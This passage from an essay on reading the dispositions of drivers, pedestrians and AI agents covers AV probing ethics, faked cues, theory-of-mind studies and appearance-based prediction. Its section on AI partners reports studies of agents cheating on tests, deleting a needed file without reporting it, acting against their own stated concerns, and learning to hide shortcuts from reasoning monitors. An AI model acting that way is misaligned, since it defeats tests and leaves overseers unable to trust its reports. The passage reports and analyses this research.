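The planner that Chakravarty and colleagues published in 2026 adds a limit on risk. For each way the other driver might behave, it simulates a set of possible futures and averages the penalties for the worst few (5 out of 100 with their best settings), a measure called conditional value at risk. The planner can choose a probe only if that average stays below a fixed limit. It also favours plans that bring the AV's movement close to a target that engineers have chosen as safe and cooperative, to encourage the other driver to do the same.

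This limit rules out probes that often go badly, but it guards poorly against rare disasters. If a probe would cause a crash once in 1,000 attempts, about 90% of random sets of 100 futures would contain no crash. Engineers set the limit in advance, and the planner doesn't measure how much risk the other driver would tolerate, though Chakravarty and colleagues describe the limit as keeping probes within human risk tolerance.

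The planner gains speed by reducing that driver's margin for error. In simulated merges, it left an average gap of 7.6 metres to the other vehicle, compared with 8.1 to 9.8 metres for the three rival planners. Chakravarty and colleagues call the smaller gap deliberate and safe.

The junction example also shows how hard it is to separate finding out what a driver intends from influencing it. An autonomous vehicle (AV) and another car arrive together, and neither has priority. The AV makes small forward movements, and the other driver takes them as a commitment to go first and yields. The driver may have had no intention either way until the AV moved, so the outcome doesn't show that the driver was already going to yield.

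### Negotiation or experiment

One argument for seeing probing as ordinary negotiation is that drivers already do it. They inch forward at junctions and drift towards a lane they want to enter, and other road users expect this. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Li and colleagues model lane changes with a reward for finding out what others want. They argue that every movement conveys information, whether or not the driver means it to. If so, an AV can't avoid influencing people, because waiting influences them too. An AV that never probes also has to act on worse guesses or block the road.

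The opposing view is that a probe puts a person at risk for someone else's benefit, without their knowledge or agreement. A human driver who edges forward shares the danger, but an empty robotaxi has no passengers to be hurt. When a car tests whether a driver is paying attention, distracted drivers are most at risk because they may not notice the hazard it creates. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested whether people accept being probed. The pedestrians in Soni and Fox's experiment signed consent forms before walking in front of a very slow vehicle. A robotaxi that inches towards a crossing is likely to be moving faster, and the pedestrians there have not consented.

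Scale mostly changes who is responsible for injuries, though it seems to make the objection stronger. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars edges forward 300,000 times a day to see whether people yield, with a one in 10 million chance of injuring someone each time. The fleet would injure someone about every 33 days on average. Human drivers who edged forward as often and as carefully would cause as many injuries, but through thousands of separate decisions. The company made one decision for the whole fleet, and can change it after measuring the results.

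The two sides may agree about some probes. A careful driver would inch into a junction they had to cross anyway, so what the AV learns by doing so is a by-product. Braking on an open highway to see whether the driver behind is awake is purely a test, and most drivers would be furious if a human did it. The planner that Hsu and colleagues built gets no reward for information itself, so it has no incentive to brake like this. A planner with a separate reward for information may do it whenever *λ* is low enough. A reasonable rule would allow only probes that a careful human driver would make for the sake of the journey, at no greater risk to others. This rule would not settle whether a company may keep what its cars learn about a particular driver and use it at the next junction.

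### Pedestrians and cars that always stop

People can predict and influence autonomous vehicles (AVs) too. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball used the game of Chicken to argue that pedestrians will claim priority over cars they know are cautious. Pedestrians now hesitate to step out partly because a driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop, and they would lose that reason if AVs reliably stopped. He expected this to favour walking in cities and to make AVs slow, and therefore less attractive to their users.

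The argument holds only if the pedestrian is nearly certain that the car will stop. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, a pedestrian who is completely certain gets 1.5 by going and 1 by waiting, and the severity of a collision does not matter because the chance of one is zero. But if a collision scores −1,000, the pedestrian does better by waiting even if the car fails to stop only once in 1,000 times. Unreliable human drivers therefore give pedestrians a reason to wait that a perfectly reliable machine would not.

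Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, raise the same worry about human drivers as well as pedestrians, and suggest that cities may need new traffic rules. Soni and Fox propose restoring some doubt about whether the car will yield. In their version of Chicken, each side becomes more likely to yield as the two get closer, but there is always some chance that the car won't. On a real road, an operator would have to program the car to accept a small risk of hitting someone who steps out, which few regulators are likely to allow. Soni and Fox think the threat of coming uncomfortably close might be enough, which is less dangerous but keeps people off the road by intimidating them.

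Their experiment gives a small, direct example of exploitation. The safety passenger had to make three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without the passenger's protection. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments, but this is weak evidence of who would win in a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and farther away after each loss, which pushes the result towards an even split.

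### What people do around AVs

Early field studies found less change than Millard-Ball's argument might suggest. For *Ghost driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat and observed 67 people who met the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. People reported seeing no driver, yet interactions mostly went smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as someone was about to cross. A later hidden-driver study in the Netherlands, by Jamy Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), found that pedestrians did change where they looked. Groups looked at the apparently driverless car for longer than people walking alone did, but people walking alone looked longer at an ordinary car.

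These studies mostly recorded first meetings, but people can exploit a car's caution only after they learn that it will always stop. People in cities with robotaxis have had time to learn this. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car and asked its passenger for her phone number, and the car stayed where it was. They could do this only because they expected it to stop. In late 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Waymo had been making its cars more assertive. This suggests that the company thought they had been too passive for city traffic, but not that pedestrians had been taking advantage of them. Incidents and policy changes can't show whether people step out in front of robotaxis more often than in front of other cars. That would require counting how often people do each at the same crossings, before and after robotaxis became common.

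A cautious car can also get stuck when nobody is trying to exploit it. The *New York Times* reported in 2015 that a Google test car couldn't get through a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely, while they kept inching forward as they would have around any other car.

Other evidence suggests that people are more cautious around AVs. In the Chinese survey on marker lamps, for example, most pedestrians reported hesitation. Many people also don't notice that a car is automated, so they can't exploit its habits. Both findings may change as people get used to AVs.

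### Cues that people learn to fake

Once people know which cues make an autonomous vehicle (AV) yield, they can produce those cues on purpose. Suppose an AV yields to anyone with a foot off the kerb, because they may cross even if it keeps going. Say 20% of waiting pedestrians would cross regardless, and 90% of them have a foot in the road, compared with 5% of the others. Someone with a foot in the road then has an 82% chance of crossing regardless. If the others discover that the gesture makes AVs yield, and 60% of them start to use it, that chance falls to 27%. The AV now has to yield to two thirds of the people at the kerb, most of whom would have waited if it had kept going.

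A cue stays reliable if people have good reason not to fake it. Putting a foot in the road is risky in front of a human driver who may not be looking, so it will remain informative as long as pedestrians can't tell which cars are automated. With the cyan lamps that regulators are considering, pedestrians could identify those cars and know when a bluff is safe, though the lamps may be worth having for other reasons. Keeping secret which cues the cars use would help only for a while, since anyone who crosses the same road every day can find them by trial and error.

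The same thing can happen to an AV's probes. In the earlier example, a nudge was informative because 90% of attentive drivers slowed down. Suppose drivers learn that AVs always pull back after a nudge, and only 30% of attentive drivers still slow, compared with 20% of distracted ones. The nudge then removes about 0.01 bits of uncertainty instead of 0.4. A car that still relied on the old figures would also mistake attentive drivers for distracted ones when they ignored the nudge because they knew it would pull back.

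The studies of probing could not have detected this. Chakravarty and colleagues used simulated drivers with fixed reactions, and the eight people who drove for Sadigh and colleagues did not have months of experience with such a car. Sadigh and colleagues do raise the possibility that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car probes them, which would change the disposition the probe was meant to measure.

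## Can the dispositions of AI agents be read in the same way?

The oncoming car at the junction may also be self-driving, and a software agent may have to share a job with another company's agent. Peter Stone and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, named the second problem ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to cooperate with a partner it has never met without agreeing beforehand how they will work together.

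A common approach is type-based reasoning. The agent keeps a list of policies, or complete rules for choosing actions, that its partner might be following. Researchers call these policies types, and the agent gives each one a probability. Whenever the partner acts, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, then does whatever works best on average across the types.

Suppose an AI agent shares a kitchen with another agent, its partner, which either fetches ingredients, serves dishes or does whichever job is nearest. The agent starts by treating these three types as equally likely. The partner then walks to the plates. Using invented figures, a fetcher would do this 10% of the time, a server 80% and an opportunist 50%, so the probabilities of the three types become 7%, 57% and 36%. If the partner does the same again, the probabilities become 1%, 71% and 28%, and the agent should probably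 leave the plates alone and fetch ingredients.

A type can be a goal and a way of pursuing it, taken from inverse planning, or a copy of an earlier partner's program, so it need not include a motive. It matters more that the list contains a type close to the real partner. The probabilities of the types always add up to 1, so the agent will still label a partner that wanders around the kitchen at random as whichever type fits least badly. The agent therefore needs to check that the leading type predicts the partner well, not just better than the other types do.

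Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, replaced the list with a neural network. They trained it on many simulated agents moving around small grids. After briefly watching a new agent, the network could summarise the agent's habits and predict its next moves. It could also predict the behaviour of agents whose beliefs were outdated because something had moved while they couldn't see it. But these agents were of the same general kinds as those it had trained on, so its predictions could still fail for a very unfamiliar partner.

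### Keeping track of what a partner knows

Language models are trained on a lot of text about how people think, so an agent built on one may be able to guess a partner's beliefs without a list of types. In the usual test, the model is told that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and that Anne then moves it to a box. The model has to say where Sally will look for it. Many models answer such questions well, but their training data contains plenty of similar stories, and a right answer doesn't show that a model would use the inference when it had to act.

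In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession. One word is typical of the first player's profession, one of the second's, one is loosely related to both, and one is a common word related to neither. The instructions tell both players who knows whose profession. In an invented example, the players are a cook and a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, the natural choice is "herbs". If the cook knows the gardener's profession but the gardener doesn't know the cook's, both should pick "spade", because the gardener can't tell that "herbs" relates to both professions. If neither knows the other's profession, "house" is the best choice.

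Fourteen models played 90 games each, apparently with copies of themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the expected word in nearly every game where at least one player knew the other's profession. Most of the other models did so less than half the time when both players knew, and 20% to 30% of the time when only one did. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time. When neither player knew, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to consider what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that prompt.

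When only one player knew both professions, that player usually caused the failure. In the example, the cook would choose "oven" or "herbs", as if the gardener also knew both professions. A driver who assumes that an AV has noticed them braking makes much the same mistake.

The gap between models is harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the word lists, so its associations defined which words were "related", and almost all the other models were small. The experiment shows that small models confuse their own knowledge with a partner's, but it provides little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

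### Answering questions and acting on the answers

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf et al., 2026) compared how well six models could influence characters' beliefs through actions with how well they could answer questions about a story. In each of the 600 tasks, the model had a goal about what characters should believe, such as making Liam think Ava was in the break room. It could move people and objects between rooms but couldn't talk to anyone. If Ava actually had to end up somewhere else, the model had to make sure that Liam saw her in the break room and didn't see her leave. Each task also had a version in which the model only read the story and answered questions about it.

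GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks that required action and was the only model to do better than the 40 human participants, although its results varied more with the setting, such as a hospital or a wedding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse when it had to act than when it had to answer questions. On tasks involving a false belief, its odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act. At that ratio, a model that passed 90% of the question versions would pass only about 53% of the action versions. GPT-5 showed no clear difference between the two versions.

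Slater and colleagues suggest that acting is harder than answering questions partly because a model can answer questions one at a time, but when it acts it has to produce all the required beliefs together, and a move that produces one may undo another. A high score on questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent will coordinate well, at least for models like Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks also measure whether a model can produce a belief, which is a related but different skill from working out what an unfamiliar partner already believes.

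### Whether a theory-of-mind component improves teamwork

One simple way to add theory of mind is to have each agent write down what it expects its partners to do before it acts. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried this with three agents that delivered food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. The results were inconsistent: stronger models sometimes coordinated better, while weaker ones often predicted their partners wrongly and acted on the error. They attribute the harm to the extra load on weaker models, but Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest they tested, did best with the theory-of-mind component alone. All five models were old by 2026, and the strongest were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

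Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*, trained the ability instead of asking for it. During training, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, works with a copy of itself. The method takes the copy's private reasoning and compresses it into ten lists of numbers, which the main agent learns to predict from what it can see. In use, the agent no longer has access to its partner's reasoning, so it generates its own ten lists and then decides what to do. These are the average scores in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook together in a cramped kitchen:

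| Version of the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| No added theory of mind | 94.7 |
| Prompted to think about the partner | 96.4 |
| Trained to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| Trained to predict it as lists of numbers | 106.7 |
| Given the partner's real next action and intention | 117.7 |

Prompting hardly helped. In one of the three kitchens it lowered the score from 90.0 to 86.7, though that could be chance. The last row shows the effect of knowing the partner perfectly, a comparison that research on driving mostly lacks. Perfect knowledge added 23 points, and the trained agent gained 12 of them by inference.

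Sivakumaran and colleagues think words do worse because a sentence tends to commit the agent to one guess about its partner, while a list of numbers can represent several possibilities at once. That would give the trained agent something like the spread of probabilities in type-based reasoning. The trained agent also outperformed the untrained one when paired with partners it hadn't trained with. With GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, it scored 17.3 points more. This is encouraging, although any competent partner has only a few sensible things to do in a kitchen. The training also raised success in a negotiation game from 62% to 71% and made the agent better at intercepting other players' secret clues in the game Decrypto, so agents can use the skill against opponents as well as with teammates.

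### What is different about an AI partner

People often predict each other by imagining what they would do in the other person's place. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, proposes that machines start the same way with agents they have never met. The method depends on minds working alike, and two copies of one model are about as alike as minds can be. But agents that think alike can also choose the same action when they need to choose different ones. In an example from Sivakumaran and colleagues, two untrained copies of Qwen3-8B each decide to fetch the same dish. Two identical autonomous vehicles at a narrow gap could likewise both wait or both go, unless their rule depends on something that differs between them, such as which arrived first.

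An AV also learns more from each observation when other cars run copies of the same software. After meeting one of a thousand such cars, it has learned something about all of them, whereas watching one human driver reveals very little about the next. Engineers can even put a copy in the same situation twice, once with the AV edging forward and once with it standing still, and see both responses, while with a human driver they would see only one. The drawback is that an AV that misreads the software will repeat the mistake with every car that runs it.

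An update can change how every copy of an AI agent behaves overnight, which makes evidence from its past behaviour out of date. Individual drivers may be less courteous on a bad day, but a city's drivers don't all change their habits at once. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour they want. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a way to measure why some of a model's traits become more common during this training. An observer that has learned a partner's habits should therefore be less confident in its predictions whenever the partner's version might have changed.

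The same version can also behave very differently under different instructions, which an outside observer usually can't see. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this with programming problems that each had one faulty test. The agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. When agents working alone were told in one extra sentence that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. In an otherwise similar setup without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. Someone who saw only the agents' work might have concluded that they were two different models.

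People also interpret each other's behaviour using assumptions that may not apply to machines. A driver who hesitates is probably unsure, but a software agent that pauses may be waiting for a slow network. A language model can apologise without the loss of pride that an apology involves for a person. Cues that depend on physics, such as stopping distance and early braking, apply to machines much better.

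### Model identity as evidence

Copies of a model share their training, so the model's name and version may be the best available evidence of how an agent will behave. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case Faisal describes, an agent assigned to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

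These rates can serve as types. Suppose an agent knows that its partner is one of these two models, with equal probability, and that the rates apply to the job they share. If the partner cheats once, the probability that it is Gemini 3.8 Flash rises from 50% to about 99%. One honest run lowers it from 50% to only 27%, but five in a row lower it to under 1%. An agent that knows its partner's model name from the start doesn't need these observations, but the name has to be exact. In Gray Swan's reports, dated six days apart, Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

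Relying on such a rate is like judging a person by the average for a group, but the objection that individuals differ is weaker here because copies of a model differ only in their circumstances. Those circumstances still matter a great deal. An average of 8% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in two scenarios out of 25 and never in the others. An agent about to work with that model would need to know which pattern it follows.

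In Vaid's experiments, the rate at which agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated varied so much with the situation that no single number describes the model's honesty. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% did. In networks of 256 agents, with no work labelled as accepted, the share that cheated on the first problem reached 30%, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

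Recent experience also explains some of what looks like an agent's disposition. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. A partner's past conduct is therefore a much better guide while its conversation continues than after it restarts, even though the model is the same.

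Other evidence suggests that models do differ in lasting ways. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and when it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues (not the group behind MPCFormer) in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The two Claude results could differ because of the version or the setting, and either would be a reason to retest a ranking of models before applying it to another version or setting.

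*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that low-stakes tests matter because a model that cheats when little is at stake may do worse when more is. In support, Vaid cites several studies in which cheating that a model learned on some training tasks spread to unrelated ones. A low cheating rate is weaker evidence that a model will behave well. A rate of 0.8% on 25 scenarios probably rests on very few incidents, and it can't show that the model would behave equally well beside teammates that cheat or under untested instructions. A high rate is a good reason to check a partner's work closely, and a low one justifies checking less often but hardly justifies stopping.

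### Written reasoning as a cue

Unlike drivers, many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning may be the most valuable cue an AI agent provides, because it may include a plan the agent has not yet carried out. It is an indirect cue as long as the model writes it to solve the problem and not to inform a reader.

Even when an observer can read an AI agent's reasoning, it can mislead. Britain's AI Security Institute used a language model to read the reasoning and actions of AI agents in cybersecurity tests and flag any that broke the rules. The institute treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway, so an observer who trusted those concerns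 would have predicted the opposite of what happened. Asking agents afterwards doesn't work well either, since The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time.

A more serious problem arises when developers train on the cue. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. Over the run, the share of the model's shortcuts that its reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of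 the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common.

Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 were mentioned in the reasoning. At the end there would be 126 shortcuts, 80 of them mentioned. Someone who read only the reasoning would conclude that cheating had fallen by about a tenth, when it had risen by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

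Pedestrians who learn that a foot in the road stops an AV also make a cue less reliable, but they do it knowingly and for their own benefit. A model can do it without intending to deceive, because training makes whatever earns a better score more common, and here that included leaving the shortcut unmentioned. Vaid describes a similar result from Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), who added a monitor of the reasoning to the training reward and found that models under strong pressure kept cheating while their reasoning concealed it. Google gives its own run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. That protects the cue from direct pressure but may not be enough. In work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), which Vaid also cites, concealment appeared even when only the final actions were penalised.

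When an agent's work can be inspected, it is a better cue than the agent's reasoning. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that read the submitted code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. An agent that depends on a partner's code can have it checked this way before using it, much as an AV can compare another car's radio message with that car's braking. But the check comes after the partner has acted, so it can't prevent harmful actions such as deleting a file that somebody needed.

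## May a machine use a person's appearance to predict what they will do?

People who share an age, a skin tone or a make of car have much less in common than two copies of an AI model. Statistical discrimination means treating a person according to averages for a group they seem to belong to, and an AV with cameras could do it to everyone it passes. There are three main positions on whether it should:

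- **Any useful cue.** If apparent age or the type of car improves a prediction, the AV should use it like any other input.
- **Behaviour only.** The AV should use how people move and what they signal, and ignore what they look like.
- **More care, never less.** The AV may slow down because someone looks like a child, but it may not give anyone a smaller margin of safety because of how they look.

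Some research on prediction assumes that any useful cue is fair to use. *Survey on Vision-based Path Prediction* (2018) calls age and gender important for forecasting where pedestrians will walk. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) suggests age, gender and disability as inputs for future models. Whether these inputs would help depends on how much appearance reveals.

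### Age and crossing the road

*Forecasting Interactive Dynamics of Pedestrians with Fictitious Play* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a predictor that works from a single photograph. A neural network classifies each pedestrian by appearance as old or young and as male or female, and the program assumes they walk at the average speed for those groups. In the street video used, young people walked about 60% faster than old people, and men about 16% faster than women. Using these speeds reduced the program's main error score by 13% when it was given each person's destination. The reduction was only 1% when it had to predict the destination, though it also forecast fewer collisions between pedestrians. The test covered 16 scenes, which Ma and colleagues chose because people in them were avoiding each other.

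The program had to guess speeds because it had only one image. An AV takes many images a second, and two positions are enough to measure how fast someone is walking. Once the AV has measured speed, apparent age helps it predict only things that speed doesn't show, such as how large a gap in traffic the person will accept.

Older people seem to cross roads differently. According to *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a survey by Camara and colleagues, people walk more slowly with age and compensate by waiting for larger gaps in traffic. In *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023), a virtual-reality study, people over 60 waited longer in the middle of the road than people under 40, but only four of the 50 participants were over 60. Camara and colleagues also describe a comparison of people over 70 with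 people in their forties that attributes the differences to health and physical ability, not to age itself. If that is right, an unsteady walk, which is behaviour rather than appearance, is a better cue than grey hair.

The evidence is stronger for children. *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information* describes a study by O'Neal and colleagues in which children's choice of gaps in traffic, and their timing in entering them, improved steadily and reached adult levels at 14. In *Developing attentional control in naturalistic dynamic road crossing situations*, children under 11 looked more at irrelevant things and made riskier decisions when gaps were short. A child's exact age is less informative, as *An Evaluation of Parent and Child Perceptions About Pediatric Pedestrian Safety Skills* found only a modest link between age and behaviour among children.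 It also describes an experiment in which children aged seven to nine crossed quickly and often, much as experienced adults did, but with less awareness of hazards. A child can therefore move like a competent adult without having noticed the danger, so in this case appearance adds information that movement may not provide.

### Expensive cars

The best-known study of car status and driver courtesy is Piff, Stancato and colleagues' *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (2012). At a Californian crosswalk, observers rated the status of 152 cars from 1 to 5 by make, age and appearance, and noted whether each driver cut off a waiting pedestrian. About 35% did, and the odds rose by roughly half with each step up in status. But only five cars were in the lowest category and 13 in the highest. The same person rated the car and recorded what the driver did, so expectations may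 have affected the results.

In *Estimated car cost as a predictor of driver yielding behaviors for pedestrians*, Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues (2020) estimated the prices of 461 cars at two crosswalks in Las Vegas. 28% of the cars yielded, and the odds of yielding fell by about 3% for every extra $1,000 of value. At that rate, if a typical car yields 28% of the time, one worth $10,000 more yields about 22% of the time. Cars that approached during the same crossing attempt behaved very similarly, and Coughenour and colleagues attribute about 95% of the unexplained variation to differences between attempts. The behavior of the car in front is therefore probably a much better guide than price to whether a car will yield.

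Newer studies have not found the effect that Piff and colleagues reported. Greitemeyer (2023), in *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior*, observed 374 drivers at a marked crosswalk in Austria and 365 at an unmarked crossing, where stopping was only a courtesy. The car's status made no significant difference at either. The margin of error at the marked crosswalk barely includes the original effect, so this result alone doesn't rule it out. But Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Social Status and Unethical Behavior*, repeated both of the original traffic studies with large samples and found no evidence of the effect. An AV should therefore not use the price of a car to predict how courteous its driver will be.

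Cars reveal much more about neighbourhoods. In *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup of Neighborhoods Across the United States*, Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017) used software to identify the make, model and year of 22 million cars in street photographs of American cities. They used the mix of cars in each city to estimate average income and the share of Black residents, and both estimates had correlations above 0.8 with official figures. Across zip codes within Seattle, the correlation for the share of Black residents was 0.58.

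These results are about areas, and a single car is much weaker evidence about its driver. Suppose a certain make accounts for 12% of cars in one kind of neighbourhood and 6% in another. A sample of 1,000 cars would include about 120 of that make in the first kind and about 60 in the second, which leaves almost no doubt about which kind it is. Seeing one car of that make raises the probability that the neighbourhood is the first kind from 50% to only 67%, and the driver may not live there.

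### What a weak cue adds

Suppose that courteous drivers are 1.2 times as likely as others to drive a certain type of car. The figures are invented, but a ratio this low is realistic for appearance. If courteous and other drivers are equally common, seeing the car moves the probability of courtesy from 0.50 to 0.55. If the AV has already seen the driver let someone out of a side street, which raised the probability to 0.875 in the earlier example, the type of car moves it only to 0.894:

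| | Without the appearance cue | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Before any behaviour | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| After the driver lets someone out | 0.875 | 0.894 |

If each kind of driver yields as often as in that example, the chance of yielding rises from 0.50 to 0.54 in the first row and from 0.80 to 0.81 in the second. Appearance changes the estimate most before the AV has seen any behaviour, when it also has the least reason to act. The calculation assumes the two cues are independent among equally courteous drivers.

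A weak cue can still decide a borderline case. With a crash penalty of 10, the AV needed odds of 21 to 1 that the other car would yield, and early braking gave it 18 to 1. If drivers who yield are 1.2 times as likely as those who don't to be in a certain type of car, seeing that type raises the odds to 21.6 to 1. The AV then turns in front of that car but waits for a different type of car that braked the same way. A company could truthfully say that appearance barely affects its estimates, even if that small effect regularly puts the same people on the wrong side of the threshold.

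### Bias in the recordings

Human drivers also respond to appearance, and a machine that learns from them may do the same. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, had three Black and three White men take turns waiting at a marked crosswalk in Portland, Oregon. The men were in their twenties, of similar height and build, and dressed identically. Over 88 crossings, about twice as many cars drove past the Black men as the White men, and the Black men waited 32% longer. A 2014 report on the experiment by Goddard and colleagues gave average waits of 9.8 seconds for the Black men and 7.4 seconds for the White men.

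The first car to arrive stopped for Black men 49% of the time and for White men 56%, which was not a significant difference. Most of the gap came from the cars behind. Goddard and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have copied the car in front when it didn't stop.

With only three men in each group, differences between individuals, such as how they stood, could explain part of the result. Other evidence is mixed. In their study of car prices, Coughenour and colleagues found that the pedestrian's race had no significant effect. In an earlier study with women, they found that more cars drove past a Black woman than a White woman when she was already in the road at a crosswalk in a high-income area, but that drivers were less likely to yield to the White woman when she was waiting at the kerb.

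If the bias in Portland is real, a model could learn it in two ways. A planner trained to imitate human drivers learns how often they yield. Assuming that each wait ended when one car yielded, about one car in two yielded to the White men and one in three to the Black men. A planner that could distinguish the two groups would match the recordings best by yielding at the same rates. A model that forecasts what pedestrians will do could also learn that Black people tend to stay at the kerb, when they stayed because drivers didn't yield. The AV would then drive on because it expected a Black pedestrian to wait, and the pedestrian would have to wait, which would seem to confirm the forecast.

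Goddard and colleagues studied human drivers, so their experiment can't show whether any AV has learned this. Waymo's MotionLM doesn't receive camera images, so it could not learn it directly from skin tone, but a system that feeds camera images into a large network could.

### When other features stand in

Removing skin tone from the inputs may not be enough. Suppose 80% of pedestrians at crossing X and 20% at crossing Y are Black, and the rest are White. In the recordings, drivers yield to Black pedestrians a third of the time and to White pedestrians half the time. A planner trained on these recordings with the crossing as an input, but not skin tone, will learn to yield 37% of the time at X and 47% at Y. The gap of 17 percentage points between Black and White pedestrians becomes a gap of 10 points between the crossings, and White pedestrians at X now wait longer too.

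Other features can stand in for race in the same way. Gebru and colleagues found that Buicks, Chryslers and Oldsmobiles were more common in Black neighbourhoods. Each feature may be weak evidence, but a large model can combine many. If three independent features are each twice as common in one group as in another of equal size, the probability that a person belongs to the first group rises from 50% to 89% when that person has all three.

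Some features that correlate with a group are fair to use because they matter in their own right. Slow walking is more common among older people, but anyone who walks slowly takes longer to cross. A useful check is whether a feature still predicts anything among people of the same group. Walking speed passes this check, but the crossing in the example above fails it because drivers at X and Y treat people of the same race identically.

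Engineers could also change a simulated pedestrian's skin tone or clothing, keep the movement the same, and check whether the AV acts differently. This test would detect a planner that responds to the pedestrian's appearance, but it would miss bias based on the street where they are crossing. A more reliable remedy is to stop the planner from copying how often drivers yield, for example by requiring it to yield to everyone who steps up to a marked crossing. Goddard and colleagues propose a similar rule for human drivers, who would have to stop when a pedestrian activates a signal.

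### Whether accuracy is enough

The argument for using any helpful cue is that appearance makes predictions more accurate, more accurate predictions save lives, and saving lives matters more than sparing people unwelcome guesses about themselves.

The evidence supports the claim that appearance makes predictions more accurate for children, but it barely supports that claim for drivers of expensive cars. More accurate predictions also don't always save lives. Better forecasts have often failed to improve driving, and a cue makes no difference if the AV has already decided to brake. It is hard to deny that saving lives takes priority, but using car type to guess who will let the AV turn mostly saves a few seconds.

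A cue that reduces the total number of crashes can make some people less safe. Suppose older people rarely step out in front of a nearby car, so the AV drives past them a little faster and past everyone else a little slower. Crashes may fall overall, but an older person who does step out is more likely to die. The total doesn't show this harm, which is meant to be prevented by the rule that a cue may make the AV more careful but never less.

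### Individuals and averages

One objection to statistical discrimination is that judging people by group averages violates their right to be treated as individuals. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *We Are All Different* (2011), argues that using averages need not violate this right, because all evidence about a person depends on comparing them with others. Early braking is evidence that a driver will yield only because drivers who braked early in the past usually yielded. On his account, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. An autonomous vehicle that ignored a child's age would then fail to treat the child as an individual.

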